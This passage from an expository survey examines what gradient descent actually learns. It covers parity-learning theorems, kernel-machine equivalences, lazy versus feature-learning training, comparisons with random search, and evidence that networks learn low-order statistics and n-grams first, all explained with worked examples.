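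An algorithm that sees individual examples can find the hidden set quickly by Gaussian elimination, the school method of solving simultaneous equations by adding and subtracting them. Suppose there are three positions, and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for positions in the hidden set and 0 for the others. If the string 110 has odd parity, 011 has odd parity and 111 has even parity, then on the two-hour clock:

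- s₁ + s₂ = 1
- s₂ + s₃ = 1
- s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Adding the first equation to the last gives s₃ = 1. Then s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, so the hidden set is positions 1 and 3. For n positions, slightly more than n random examples are usually enough if the labels contain no errors.

Abbe and Sandon (2018) explain in *Provable limitations of deep learning* that gradient descent in effect measures how well the current network and slightly altered versions of it correlate with the target, and moves towards higher correlation. If none of them correlates noticeably with the target, gradient descent has no useful direction to move in. They trained a network to tell whether a picture contained an odd or even number of black squares. It fitted its training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones.

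Two years later, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved a strong version of this failure in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*. They consider gradient descent that averages over all possible inputs, on a network whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of n. For large enough n, it cannot learn a random parity noticeably better than chance, whatever its initial weights, even with exponentially many updates. The theorem requires random noise in each update, though this can be exponentially small. As they point out, noise of that size in the labels would not hinder Gaussian elimination, so the failure comes from the way gradient descent uses the data.

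This supports one of the critics' points, that gradient descent of this kind can't start learning without a correlation to follow, but it doesn't show that most tasks are like parity. If the hidden set has exactly k of n positions, the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen parities is one divided by the number of possible sets. For n = 100, that is 1/4,950 when k = 2 and about 1/(1.7 × 10¹³) when k = 10. Gradient descent can learn such parities efficiently if k stays fixed as n grows. Abbe and Sandon also expect pictures and sounds to be much easier. The objects in a picture correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, and that correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue, which a random network may already detect to some extent.

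Changing the input distribution can make parity easier to learn. Suppose that each bit is +1 with probability 3/4, so that its average is 1/2, and that the hidden set has three positions. For a bit in the hidden set, the average product of the bit with the label is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, because the bit appears twice in the product and its square is 1. For any other bit, the average is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. A learner that has only averages can use this difference to find the hidden bits one at a time, even though the task is the same.

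### Updates that run a chosen algorithm

The 2020 paper also proves a positive theorem. If some algorithm can learn a class of yes-or-no functions from examples, using time and data that grow no faster than a fixed power of n, then some network of similarly limited size learns them with nearly the same accuracy when SGD trains it on one example at a time. The network's initial weights do not depend on which function in the class it has to learn. To prove this, Abbe and Sandon designed a network whose weight updates carry out the algorithm.

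One part of the network is an ordinary logic circuit made of units. Training would normally change the circuit's weights and break it. To prevent this, the circuit uses units whose output stays constant once the total input is above 1.5 or below −1.5. A small change to a weight then has no effect on the output, so the gradient for that weight is 0 and the update doesn't change it.

Another part of the network serves as memory and stores each bit as the sign of a weight. To change a bit, the circuit opens a path from that weight to the network's output. The step size is chosen so that, if the network's answer is wrong, the update turns the weight w into −w (0.5 becomes −0.5, for example). While the path is closed, the slope is 0, so the bit stays as it is.

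If the network's answer is right, the loss is at its minimum and no weight changes, so the network can store something only when it makes a mistake. To store an example, it guesses the label at random, prepares to store the example with that label, and returns the opposite answer. If the guess was right, the answer is wrong, and the update writes the example and its correct label into memory. Otherwise, nothing changes and the example is lost, so the network needs about twice as many examples as the algorithm it runs.

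To learn a parity function, such a network stores examples until it can express every input as a combination of stored ones, which takes about 2n examples. It then combines the stored labels in the same way to get the correct answer for any input. It succeeds where noisy full gradient descent fails because each of its updates depends on a single example instead of a mix of all of them.

The construction meets the test for the boldest reply to the critics, that the sequence of weight updates can itself execute an algorithm. Whatever the hidden set is, each weight setting corresponds to a definite stage of the procedure, namely a list of the examples stored so far.

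However, the algorithm in this network came from the people who set its initial weights, and gradient descent only ran it. Abbe and Sandon call their choices "in many ways unreasonable". Practitioners don't use these units, the step size is so large that the weights keep overshooting, and running the algorithm directly would be far more efficient. The construction tolerates a little noise, but they also prove that SGD fails on parity if the initial weights and the updates contain enough randomness and the network does not react too abruptly to small changes in its weights. Ordinary networks start from random weights, so the construction gives little reason to expect their updates to execute an algorithm this way.

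### Is every trained network a kernel machine?

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos proved a theorem that seems to support the critics for the running model as well as for training. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, shows that, for very small steps, the output of a trained model for an input x is

y(x) = y₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where y₀(x) is the output before training, the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ, and K is the "path kernel":

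K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) dt

Here ∇y(x) lists how much the output for x would change with each weight. The dot product multiplies the corresponding entries of two such lists and adds the results, and the integral adds up the dot products along the training path. Two inputs are similar in this sense if the same changes to the weights affect the outputs for both. The coefficient aᵢ depends on how sensitive the loss was to the output for xᵢ during training.

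The proof uses little more than the chain rule. At every moment, each training example xᵢ pushes the weights in the direction that reduces its own error. That push changes the output for x by an amount proportional to ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ). Adding up these changes over all the examples and all of training gives the total change in the output for x.

Domingos describes kernel machines as "a learning method that simply memorizes the data" and compares new inputs with it. He concludes that a network's weights are a superposition of its training examples. He also doubts that deep networks discover new representations of their data, and suggests that the theorem helps explain why they can fail on inputs far from any training example. If all this is right, every trained network's output depends on how similar the new input is to its training examples.

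The one-weight model, trained only on x = 2 and y = 6, shows why the conclusion does not follow. Its output wx changes by x for each unit change in w. Apart from a factor for the length of training, the similarity between an input x and the training example is therefore 2x, and the coefficient is 1.5. For x = 1,000, the similarity is 2,000 and the formula gives the correct answer, 1.5 × 2,000 = 3,000. One can describe this calculation as a comparison with a remembered example. But the running model only multiplies by 3, and it contains neither the example nor the training path that the formula requires.

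Domingos's equation also has a technical problem. An ordinary kernel machine uses the same coefficients for every input, but Domingos concedes in a remark that his aᵢ depend on x, as does the starting output y₀(x). Coefficients that can vary freely with x can reproduce any function. Given a single training example whose similarity to x is not zero, one can divide the desired change in output by that similarity and use the result as the coefficient. The form of the equation therefore does not restrict how the model behaves away from its training data.

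Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, removed part of this problem. They found that training steps of the size people use in practice depart enough from the smooth path to cause significant errors in earlier kernel formulas. Their formula is exact for steps of ordinary size. It has a separate kernel machine for each update, with coefficients that don't depend on the new input. For networks that sort inputs into classes and train with the usual loss, these combine into a single kernel machine. The result requires the untrained network to give the same output for every input, which they arrange by setting the final layer's weights to 0. The kernel also treats training examples differently from other inputs.

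For these classifiers, the objection about varying coefficients no longer applies. But training still shapes the kernel, and a kernel can contain the whole solution to a task. On the seven-hour clock, for example, the similarity of two pairs could be defined as 1 if their sums match and 0 if they do not. With this kernel, 5 + 4 is similar to 1 + 1 and 6 + 3 but not to 5 + 3. A machine that copies the answer of a similar training pair is always right, as long as each of the seven answers occurs in the training data. The machine compares new pairs with stored ones, but it has to add on the clock to calculate their similarity. So even if we know that a network is equivalent to a kernel machine, we need to know how it computes similarity to tell whether it adds.

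### Fixed features and feature learning

The critics' reading is much more convincing when training cannot change the kernel. If every weight moves only slightly, a network behaves almost as if its output depended linearly on its weights. The lists ∇y(x) then stay as they were at the start, and so does the similarity between any two inputs. This similarity is called the neural tangent kernel, and the network's design and random initial weights determine it. The network learns only how to weight features it already has.

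Simon and colleagues describe two ways that very wide networks can train. With the usual scale of initial weights, each weight and each inner unit changes by a negligible amount during training, but together these changes have a large effect on the output. Theorists call this "lazy" training. If the final layer starts with much smaller weights, the inner units have to change more to reduce the loss, and this changes what they respond to. This is called feature learning, or "rich" training.

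Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment that shows the difference between lazy training, in which a network keeps a fixed kernel, and feature learning. A network with 200 units learned to imitate one with three units, on inputs of two numbers. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 30, its weights barely moved, although the loss fell. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the directions to which the three units responded. Both runs reduced the same loss by gradient descent, so a single scale factor can determine which kind of training occurs. Large models may therefore do both at different stages. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that the fine-tuning of language models, which adjusts them after their main training, is close to lazy.

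Feature learning can greatly reduce the amount of data a network needs. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) considers inputs made of d random numbers and an output that depends only on the input's position z along one hidden direction. If the output is a polynomial in z of degree q, kernel methods that treat all directions alike need on the order of d^q examples, which is about a million for d = 100 and q = 3. The paper proves that a two-layer network can learn such a function from a number of examples roughly proportional to d, apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on q.

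Their proof also bears on the claim that networks can provide only correlations. For one unit with squared error, the part of the gradient that contains the correct output y is an average of y times some function of the input. Lee and colleagues call such an average a correlational query. Let z, the input's component along a hidden direction, follow the standard normal distribution, and let y = z³ − 3z. The averages of yz and yz² are both 0, so correlating y with z or z² does not reveal the direction. Squaring the output does reveal it, because the average of y²z² is 42, compared with 6 for a perpendicular direction.

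Using the same batch twice can have the effect of squaring or otherwise transforming y, even though the loss does not require this. After the first update, the weights depend on the values of y in the batch. In the second, these values pass through the unit's nonlinear function and are multiplied by y again, so the gradient contains averages of transformed outputs. The theorem uses a variant of SGD that trains one layer at a time, with specially chosen units. In an accompanying experiment with an ordinary network of 1,024 units, training that reused data reached a low error with roughly d examples, while training that used each example once did not begin to find the direction with on the order of d² examples. Gradient descent can therefore use more than correlations between inputs and outputs, although a critic can still call the average of a squared output a statistic.

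A recent theorem limits how much feature learning can achieve without favourable data. Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, compare SGD with a method that draws random features before training and then adjusts only their weights. They assume that SGD, with batches large enough for its coarsely rounded gradients, can learn every function in some class whatever the distribution of the inputs. It follows that, however a function is drawn from the class, a weighted sum of random features can approximate it with 99 per cent probability. The number of features needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of updates, the number of weights SGD trains and the precision of the gradients.

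Karchmer and Malach think this result is better understood as a limit on gradient descent than as good news for random features. Random features cannot represent most parities efficiently, so SGD of this kind cannot learn parities under every distribution of inputs, although it can learn them under some. The theorem concerns what a sum of random features could approximate, and it applies only to classes that SGD can learn under all distributions. It does not imply that trained networks use random features. Where feature learning has a large advantage over random features, the network must be relying on something about its particular inputs. For example, the biased bits above give a learner information about the hidden set that uniform bits do not.

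### Averages over the model's own attempts

All of these theorems assume a fixed source of examples. In a language model's first stage of training, the source is mostly text that people have written, and critics often have the statistics of that text in mind. In reinforcement learning, which developers use in later stages, the model produces answers and a program or another model scores them. The gradient is then an average over those answers, with more weight on the ones that score well. As the model changes during training, its answers change, and so do the data.

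Suppose a model answers 5 + 4 on the seven-hour clock correctly with probability p, and scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If a single weight w controls p through the logistic function used in logistic regression, the slope of the average score with respect to w is p(1 − p). At p = 0.1 the slope is 0.09, and training makes the right answer more common even if no training text contains it. At p = 0.000001 the slope is only about 0.000001, because there are almost no correct answers to reinforce. Scoring without partial credit thus creates a difficulty much like that of parity. A model needs some earlier success, often from training on human text, before it can learn more from its own attempts.

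## Experiments comparing gradient descent with undirected search

Calling gradient descent blind can also mean that it finds good weights by luck. Researchers have tested this by comparing it with undirected search, which tries possibilities at random until one fits the data. Some ask whether training looks like a random search, and others whether a random search, given enough time, would find networks that generalise as well as those found by gradient descent.

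### A million attempts at parity

Parity suits the first question because a partly correct guess at the hidden set predicts the label no better than chance. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on strings of 10, 20 or 30 random bits, where the label was the parity of 2, 3 or 4 of those bits. They tested 15 main designs, including ordinary two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 units, single units with an oscillating response, and networks that multiply several weighted sums together. Every update used new examples.

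They varied the batch size from 1 to 1,024 and tried three losses and three kinds of random initial weights. In every combination, with at least one of four step sizes, at least five of 25 runs reached 100 per cent accuracy on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 updates. This standard is lenient, but the experiments covered a wide range of set-ups. A small transformer and the narrowest two-layer networks were less reliable and needed batches of at least 16.

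The number of updates grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. A search through all subsets of 30 bits would cover about a billion candidates, and that number doubles with each extra bit. However, this comparison alone does not rule out random search, because there are only 27,405 sets of exactly four bits among 30. A random search limited to sets of the right size would also take a number of steps that grows as a power of n. Barak and colleagues reply that nothing in the networks or their initial weights favours small sets, so it is unclear how a random search would be limited to them.

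Their other observations are harder to explain by luck. Suppose a search guesses one of the 4,060 sets of three bits at random at each step. It is most likely to finish on its first step, and less likely to finish on each later one. Out of a million such searches, nearly 10,000 would finish within 40 steps, although the median is about 2,800. Barak and colleagues trained networks a million times, and no run succeeded in far fewer updates than the median run.

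They also trained several networks from the same initial weights on different examples. These runs took similar times, so training time depended much more on the initial weights than on the examples. For longer strings, training times grew faster than the original power of n, which would not happen in a random search through sets of a fixed size. If each unit guessed independently, doubling the width would halve the expected time, but on 40 bits with a hidden set of three, training times levelled off in wide networks.

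### How the gradient finds the hidden bits

A single unit shows what gradient descent can use before the error improves. Suppose the input is five bits, x₁ to x₅, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is y = x₁x₂. The unit computes a weighted sum of the bits, with every weight equal to 1, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the loss is −y times this output, the slope of the average loss with respect to the weight on xᵢ is minus the average of yxᵢ, where inputs with a negative sum count as 0.

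For the first bit, yx₁ equals x₂ because x₁² = 1. Its average is 3/16, since a bit is more often +1 when the sum is positive. For the third bit, the average of x₁x₂x₃ is −1/16. An update therefore raises the weights of the two relevant bits by 3/16 of the step size and lowers the other three weights by 1/16. The weights now distinguish the relevant bits from the others, although the unit still cannot compute the parity.

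In this kind of set-up, the signal weakens as the problem grows, in proportion to 1/n^((k−1)/2), which is about 1/164 for n = 30 and k = 4. Distinguishing it from chance variation then takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples, or 27,000. Barak and colleagues prove that two-layer networks can learn parities in this way from large batches and specially chosen initial weights. They leave open why small batches and ordinary random initial weights also worked in the experiments.

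The paper analyses a network in which the growth of the signal can be followed exactly. The network divides the bits into blocks, each containing one hidden bit, then computes a weighted sum for each block and multiplies the sums. On average, the gradient changes only the weights of the hidden bits, and each of these weights grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. With three blocks, very small steps and all weights starting at 1, each hidden bit's weight w grows at the rate w², so it equals 1/(1 − t) at time t.

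Suppose that each block has 100 bits. The 99 irrelevant bits typically add up to about 10 in one direction or the other, so the hidden bit has little influence on the sign of its block until its weight is close to 10. The resulting error is as follows:

| Time | Weight of each hidden bit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 49.97% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 49.8% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 0.1% |

By time 0.5, the three important weights have doubled, while the error has fallen by less than 0.2 percentage points. Someone who saw only the error would think that the network had made no progress and then got lucky. In their experiments, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure rose gradually while the error stayed near 50 per cent, and it distinguished networks learning a parity from networks training on noise.

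Gradient descent is therefore directed on this task, although, as in the one-weight model, it does not plan ahead. The early updates help because they increase the weights on the hidden bits, which makes the next gradient stronger.

### Guess and check

Even if gradient descent directs the search for weights, that direction might affect only how long the search takes. In the 2023 conference paper *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues asked whether gradient descent is needed to avoid weight settings that fit the training data but are useless on new data. Their simplest alternative, guess-and-check, repeatedly draws all the weights at random until a network fits every training example.

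Chiang and colleagues tested this on LeNet, a small image classifier with over 10,000 weights. The network had to distinguish two classes of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, or of small photographs from CIFAR-10, given 2 to 32 training images. Some settings of LeNet's weights classify all the training images correctly but get 10,000 test images wrong. Yet they reported that the guessed networks did about as well on new images as networks trained by gradient descent. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that most weight settings that fit the training data also generalise well, so one chosen at random from among them probably will too.

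In slides for a talk, Chiang and colleagues explain that they compared guessed networks with trained networks that had similar losses, after adjusting for the size of the weights. They say gradient descent would have done much better without this matching, because most guessed networks had higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another problem with the original experiments, which started gradient descent from weights between −1 and 1, an unusually wide range for this network. Its outputs were so large that the loss became tiny as soon as the network classified the training images correctly, and the updates almost stopped. Guess-and-check doesn't have this problem, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number changes the size of LeNet's outputs but not which class it chooses.

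Peleg and Hein used gradient descent and guess-and-check to make 2,000 networks each from 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initial weights, average test accuracy was 83.6 per cent for gradient descent and 82.8 per cent for guess-and-check. With standard initial weights, gradient descent reached 96.3 per cent, while guess-and-check did not improve. Applying gradient descent to guessed networks that already fitted the data raised their test accuracy in almost every case.

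The results partly support both sides. Coin tosses would get 50 per cent of the test images right, while random networks that fit just 16 examples get 83 per cent right because of LeNet's design. But gradient descent reduces the error from about 17 per cent to 4 per cent. Peleg and Hein also found that widening the networks improved the results of gradient descent but had little effect on guess-and-check. Adding layers tended to make both worse, at least with so few examples.

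These experiments are small because guessing quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. Random yes-or-no answers fit 16 examples about once in 65,536 attempts and 32 examples about once in 4.3 billion. For the 30 training pairs on the seven-hour clock, the odds are about one in 2 × 10²⁵. For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used other methods, such as changing one weight at a time, and reported accuracy similar to that of gradient descent. They concede that these runs do not directly support the volume hypothesis. A method that keeps changes that improve the loss is still a directed search, even though it never calculates a gradient.

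### What random networks prefer

Random weights can produce some functions more often than others because many weight settings produce the same function. The single unit that cannot add on the two-hour clock is an example. There are 16 possible ways to answer the four sums, but if the unit's two weights and its constant are random numbers between −1 and 1, it gives the same answer to all four sums 54 per cent of the time. The bias towards simple functions exists before any training, but it only helps if the network's design favours the right function.

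Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, measured how closely gradient descent follows such preferences. They treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to a fixed set of test inputs. For each experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks and counted how often each function appeared. They then estimated how often each function would appear if they drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training data. This second distribution is called a Bayesian posterior because it conditions the probabilities of functions in random networks on the training data.

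The two sets of probabilities correlated closely for several network designs and variants of gradient descent, on two-class tasks with images, film reviews and other data. The estimated probabilities for random networks varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and gradient descent mostly reached functions in the tiny fraction that were highly probable. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalise mainly because of their design, and that the training method has a smaller effect. Their estimates for random networks used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, so Peleg and Hein doubt that the conclusion applies to practical ones. A close correlation over such a large range can also hide differences in accuracy that matter in practice.

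A later study, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), changed how strongly random networks favoured simple functions. By combining this preference with how well each function fitted the data, it accurately predicted which functions gradient descent would reach on small yes-or-no tasks. The preference helped because simple functions could capture structure in the data.

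Recent theorems support each side under different conditions. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) consider a network drawn uniformly at random from all networks of a given size that fit the data. They show that if a much smaller network can explain the data, the random one is likely to generalise from far fewer examples than its number of weights would suggest. This is because the small network can be placed inside the large one while leaving most of the other weights free. In a layer with 100 units, for instance, a copy of a 5-unit network restricts only about 500 of the 10,000 weights, those leading into its 5 units. Such copies therefore take up a large part of the weight space. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that drawing a network this way is not a feasible method of training.

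*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that guess-and-check can do worse than gradient descent. The paper studies networks that reconstruct a table of numbers from incomplete measurements. For example, if each row is a multiple of the first, the first row is 1, 2, and the second row starts with 2, the missing entry must be 4. In a very wide two-layer linear network with random weights, each entry is a sum over many units, and the four entries become almost independent. Random weights that fit the three known entries are therefore hardly more likely than others to give the correct fourth.

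Alexander and colleagues show that as a network gets wider, guess-and-check becomes no better than ignoring the data, in cases where earlier work had proved that gradient descent generalises well. When they add layers to linear networks, guess-and-check improves until it generalises perfectly. The width result is consistent with Madhow and Wang, whose bound on the error also gets weaker as the network gets wider. Whether gradient descent generalises better than guess-and-check thus depends on the network's width and depth as well as the task.

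Sudden generalisation on modular arithmetic can occur without a neural network. In *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues repeatedly fitted a kernel machine to the training pairs. After each round, they measured which features of the input most affected its answers and adjusted its similarity measure to emphasise them. Accuracy on hidden pairs was near chance at first, then rose sharply to almost 100 per cent, even though the machine fitted its training pairs exactly throughout. So neither layers of units nor gradient descent on their weights is necessary for this effect. But each round builds on the previous one, so this method is also a directed search. The machine's final answers are still weighted sums of similarities, but the similarity measure now reflects the circular structure of modular arithmetic.

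### Random changes to a trained model

Random search is much more effective when it starts from a model that gradient descent has already trained. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) introduced RandOpt, which adds random noise to the weights of pretrained language models. They tested up to 5,000 altered copies on a task, kept the best ones, and combined their answers by voting.

For models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, RandOpt with 50 voters mostly matched or outperformed standard methods of further training, such as the reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO, with the same amount of training compute. The tasks included mathematics, programming and chemistry. Part of the gain came from better formatting rather than better reasoning. The vote also requires 50 models to answer each question, while models trained with some of the standard methods answered only once, which put those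 methods at a disadvantage.

In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, the share of random changes that improved performance by a given amount rose steadily with model size. Most of the improved copies did better on some tasks and worse on others. The method does not work starting from an untrained model, because the chance of guessing billions of useful weights is negligible.

Gan and Isola reproduced this difference in a small network that predicts how a curve continues. Before the network was trained, random changes to its weights barely affected the shape of its predictions. After it had learned several types of curve, similar changes produced many different continuations, some of which closely followed a new line. Gradient descent had already built features for these types of curve, so a random change could shift the network's predictions toward one type or another. The success of random search near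 a trained model therefore doesn't show that random search could have produced the model.

### One image, two kinds of network

These comparisons are all based mainly on the networks' outputs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares the insides of networks that produce the same outputs but come from different kinds of search. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so running it on every point draws a picture. Drawing the response of each inner unit in the same way shows how the network builds the final image from simpler patterns.

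The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and a program produced variations of them. The program could change weights and add units and connections. One line of choices led to a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted it into an ordinary layered network that does the same calculations, and used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull.

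The evolved network represented the image in an orderly way, for example by reusing symmetrical patterns. The trained network had a disorganised structure that the researchers call a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job in different places, and entangled because changing one feature also changes unrelated ones. Varying single weights was a much better way to change meaningful parts of the image in the evolved network than in the trained one.

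Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may have the same defect, with several disconnected mechanisms for a single skill such as adding numbers. This would support the critics, because a network made of many partial rules could fail on cases that none of the rules cover. But the skull experiment is weak evidence about language models, because each network has to produce only one image, and Kumar and colleagues describe their work as a position paper in a toy domain.

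The experiment does not isolate the effect of the gradient either. Picbreeder's visitors had no fixed target, and its networks grew as they evolved, while gradient descent had to train a network of fixed design to reproduce a particular image. Kumar and colleagues expect that evolution towards a single fixed target would often produce fractured representations too, and that a more open-ended use of gradient descent might produce fewer. The orderly structure may therefore come from how people explored the images rather than from the absence of gradients.

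The experiment is more convincing as evidence that the same behaviour can have different causes. The picture contains the network's output for every point on the grid, so two networks that draw the same picture agree on every input, not just on a test sample. Their differences appear only when someone examines the inner units or changes a weight.

Similarly, the parity experiments show that the gradient led training to the hidden bits, but not how the trained network uses them. A network that correctly classifies 8,192 random 30-bit strings has almost certainly found those bits, but it could be counting how many of them are −1 and checking whether the count is even, or multiplying them together in stages.

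## Experiments on which statistics a network uses as it learns

The label in the parity experiments depended on a single hidden pattern, but photographs and text contain many patterns at once. Some are simple, such as the average brightness of a pixel or the frequency of a word, while others exist only in combinations of many pixels or words. Researchers can make artificial data that keep the simple patterns and destroy the rest. They can then compare a network's performance on the real and artificial data to tell when in training it begins to use more than the simple patterns.

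### Moments and n-grams

A moment is the average of a product of inputs, and its order is the number of factors in the product. First-order moments are the means of single inputs, such as the brightness of one pixel. Second-order moments are averages of products of two inputs. Together with the means, they give the covariances, which measure how much two inputs rise and fall together. Higher-order moments involve three or more factors.

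Suppose each bit of a string is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the strings are sorted into two classes by their label. If the label is x₁x₂, every bit averages 0 in both classes, but the average of x₁x₂ is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, so the classes have the same means and different covariances. If the label is x₁x₂x₃, the two classes have the same means and covariances and first differ in a third-order statistic, the average of x₁x₂x₃.

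Moments can also be defined for text by giving every token in the vocabulary its own input at each position, equal to 1 if the token is there and 0 if not. The average of the input for "the" is then the frequency of "the", and the average product of the inputs for "the" at one position and "dog" at the next is the frequency of "the dog". *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) proves that moments and n-gram frequencies are equivalent in this way if n-grams with gaps are included.

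They also give an informal reason to expect networks to learn low orders first. For a single input x with mean μ, the average loss is

L(μ) + L″(μ)/2 × average of (x − μ)² + L‴(μ)/6 × average of (x − μ)³ + …

where L″ and L‴ are the second and third derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. The divisors grow quickly (the next is 24), so the higher orders probably contribute little to the loss at the start. Training can later make their derivatives large enough to matter.

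### Images with matching statistics

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) analysed a single unit that learns to separate two classes of points. Its weights first line up with the difference between the class means, then adjust for the covariances within each class. Later still, fourth-order correlations turn the boundary towards the line that separates the classes perfectly. To illustrate the first two stages, suppose the class means differ by 1 on each of two unrelated measurements, but the variance within a class is 1 for the first measurement and 4 for the second. The unit begins by weighting the measurements equally, then moves towards giving the second a quarter of the weight of the first, which is also the weighting given by Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard statistical method.

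The boundary is a straight line throughout training, so the unit never learns a more complex kind of rule. The line's direction just comes to depend on more properties of the data.

For deep networks, Refinetti and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 photographs, which belong to ten classes such as cats and trucks. They trained a standard image classifier, ResNet18, on the real photographs. Starting from the same initial weights, they also trained it on three artificial substitutes, and they tested every version on real photographs:

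| Artificial training images | What they share with the photographs | Accuracy matches real training for about |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from one Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution per class | Mean and covariance of each class | 50 steps |
| Output of ten image generators, one per class | Mean, covariance and some higher-order correlations | 1,000 steps |
| Output of a stronger image generator | A closer match at higher orders | 2,000 steps |

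For the first 50 steps, then, nothing in the photographs beyond means and covariances made a noticeable difference to the network's accuracy. The two later figures are harder to interpret. The ideal test would use images whose correlations stop at the third order, but no such distribution exists, because a distribution with any correlations that don't follow from its means and covariances has them at infinitely many orders. The generated images therefore differ from photographs at many orders at once, and the experiment doesn't show which order the network had reached after 1,000 steps.

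Two networks could also have the same accuracy for different reasons. Belrose and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks only on real images and testing them on artificial ones throughout training. They reasoned that if a network uses only low-order statistics, giving images of one class the low-order statistics of another should change its answers, while removing the higher-order statistics should not lower its accuracy.

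The test of the first prediction edits the images in class A as little as possible while giving them the mean and covariance of class B. Suppose one pixel has mean 100 and standard deviation 20 in class A, and mean 150 and standard deviation 10 in class B. The edit changes a value x to 150 + (10/20)(x − 100), so a brightness of 120, one standard deviation above the mean for A, becomes 160, one standard deviation above the mean for B. A similar formula uses the full covariances to edit all the pixels together. An edited aeroplane can still look like an aeroplane to a person.

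The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was the class that had supplied the statistics. A network unaffected by the edit would score well below the 10 per cent expected from guessing, because it would still output the original class. Networks of a modern design, ConvNeXt, scored over 40 per cent after 1,024 training steps. By the end of training, at 65,536 steps, the networks were much less sensitive to such edits, and their scores had often dropped below 10 per cent.

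To test the second prediction, Belrose and colleagues generated images that matched the low-order statistics of each class but were otherwise as random as possible. Early in training, some networks on some datasets classified images made of independently drawn pixels more accurately than real images. Accuracy on images that matched only first-order statistics peaked earlier and at a lower level than accuracy on images that also matched the covariances.

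The loss on such images typically falls and then rises during training. Suppose an untrained network gives the correct class a probability of 10 per cent, for a loss of 2.3 (the negative natural logarithm of the probability). As it learns the means and covariances, the probability might rise to 40 per cent and the loss fall to 0.9. Later the network starts to rely on features these images lack, such as the outline of a wing. The probability might then fall to 5 per cent and the loss rise to 3.0, even though the network is still improving on real photographs. The rise was slight for the handwritten digits of MNIST, probably because means and covariances are enough to generate recognisable digits.

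### The same order in language models

Belrose and colleagues ran a similar test on Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights and public copies saved at many points in training. They generated some sequences using only the frequencies of single tokens in Pythia's training text, and others using only the frequencies of token pairs. Pythia's loss on these sequences reached a low point between training steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,024. The low point came earlier for single tokens than for pairs. Unlike the image classifiers' loss, Pythia's loss fell again after step 1,024, apparently because the models had begun to infer the frequencies from the earlier tokens in each sequence.

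Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the same order in ordinary English. They compared the predictions of 1,418 saved copies of language models, some of them from two designs that are not transformers, with n-gram frequencies from the models' training text. The test sentences did not occur in that text. In every type of model, predictions were at first most similar to the frequencies of single words, then to those of two-word runs, and so on up to five-word runs. As the similarity to longer runs grew, the similarity to shorter ones declined, especially in larger models.

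The researchers also tried to reproduce each model's log-probability for a word with a weighted sum of three quantities: the word's frequency, its five-word n-gram probability, and how similar its meaning was to that of the preceding words. At the point in training when single-word frequency mattered most, this sum accounted for 86 to 98 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. The share then fell, most in the largest models, but after the first steps of training it was never less than half.

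These figures fit the critics' description of early training well. They are weaker evidence about the finished models, because any good predictor of English must give common words a higher probability. An adder trained on sums from the seven-hour clock, such as "5 + 4 = 2", would likewise match the five-token frequencies in its training text without using them. An n-gram model would differ from the adder only on sums missing from that text, where the n-gram model would have to fall back on shorter runs such as "+ 4 =".

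Some traces of the early stages remain. Michaelov and colleagues found that fully trained models still give common words more probability than the five-word frequencies imply. They also cite studies in which large models completed a familiar phrase even when the context required a different ending.

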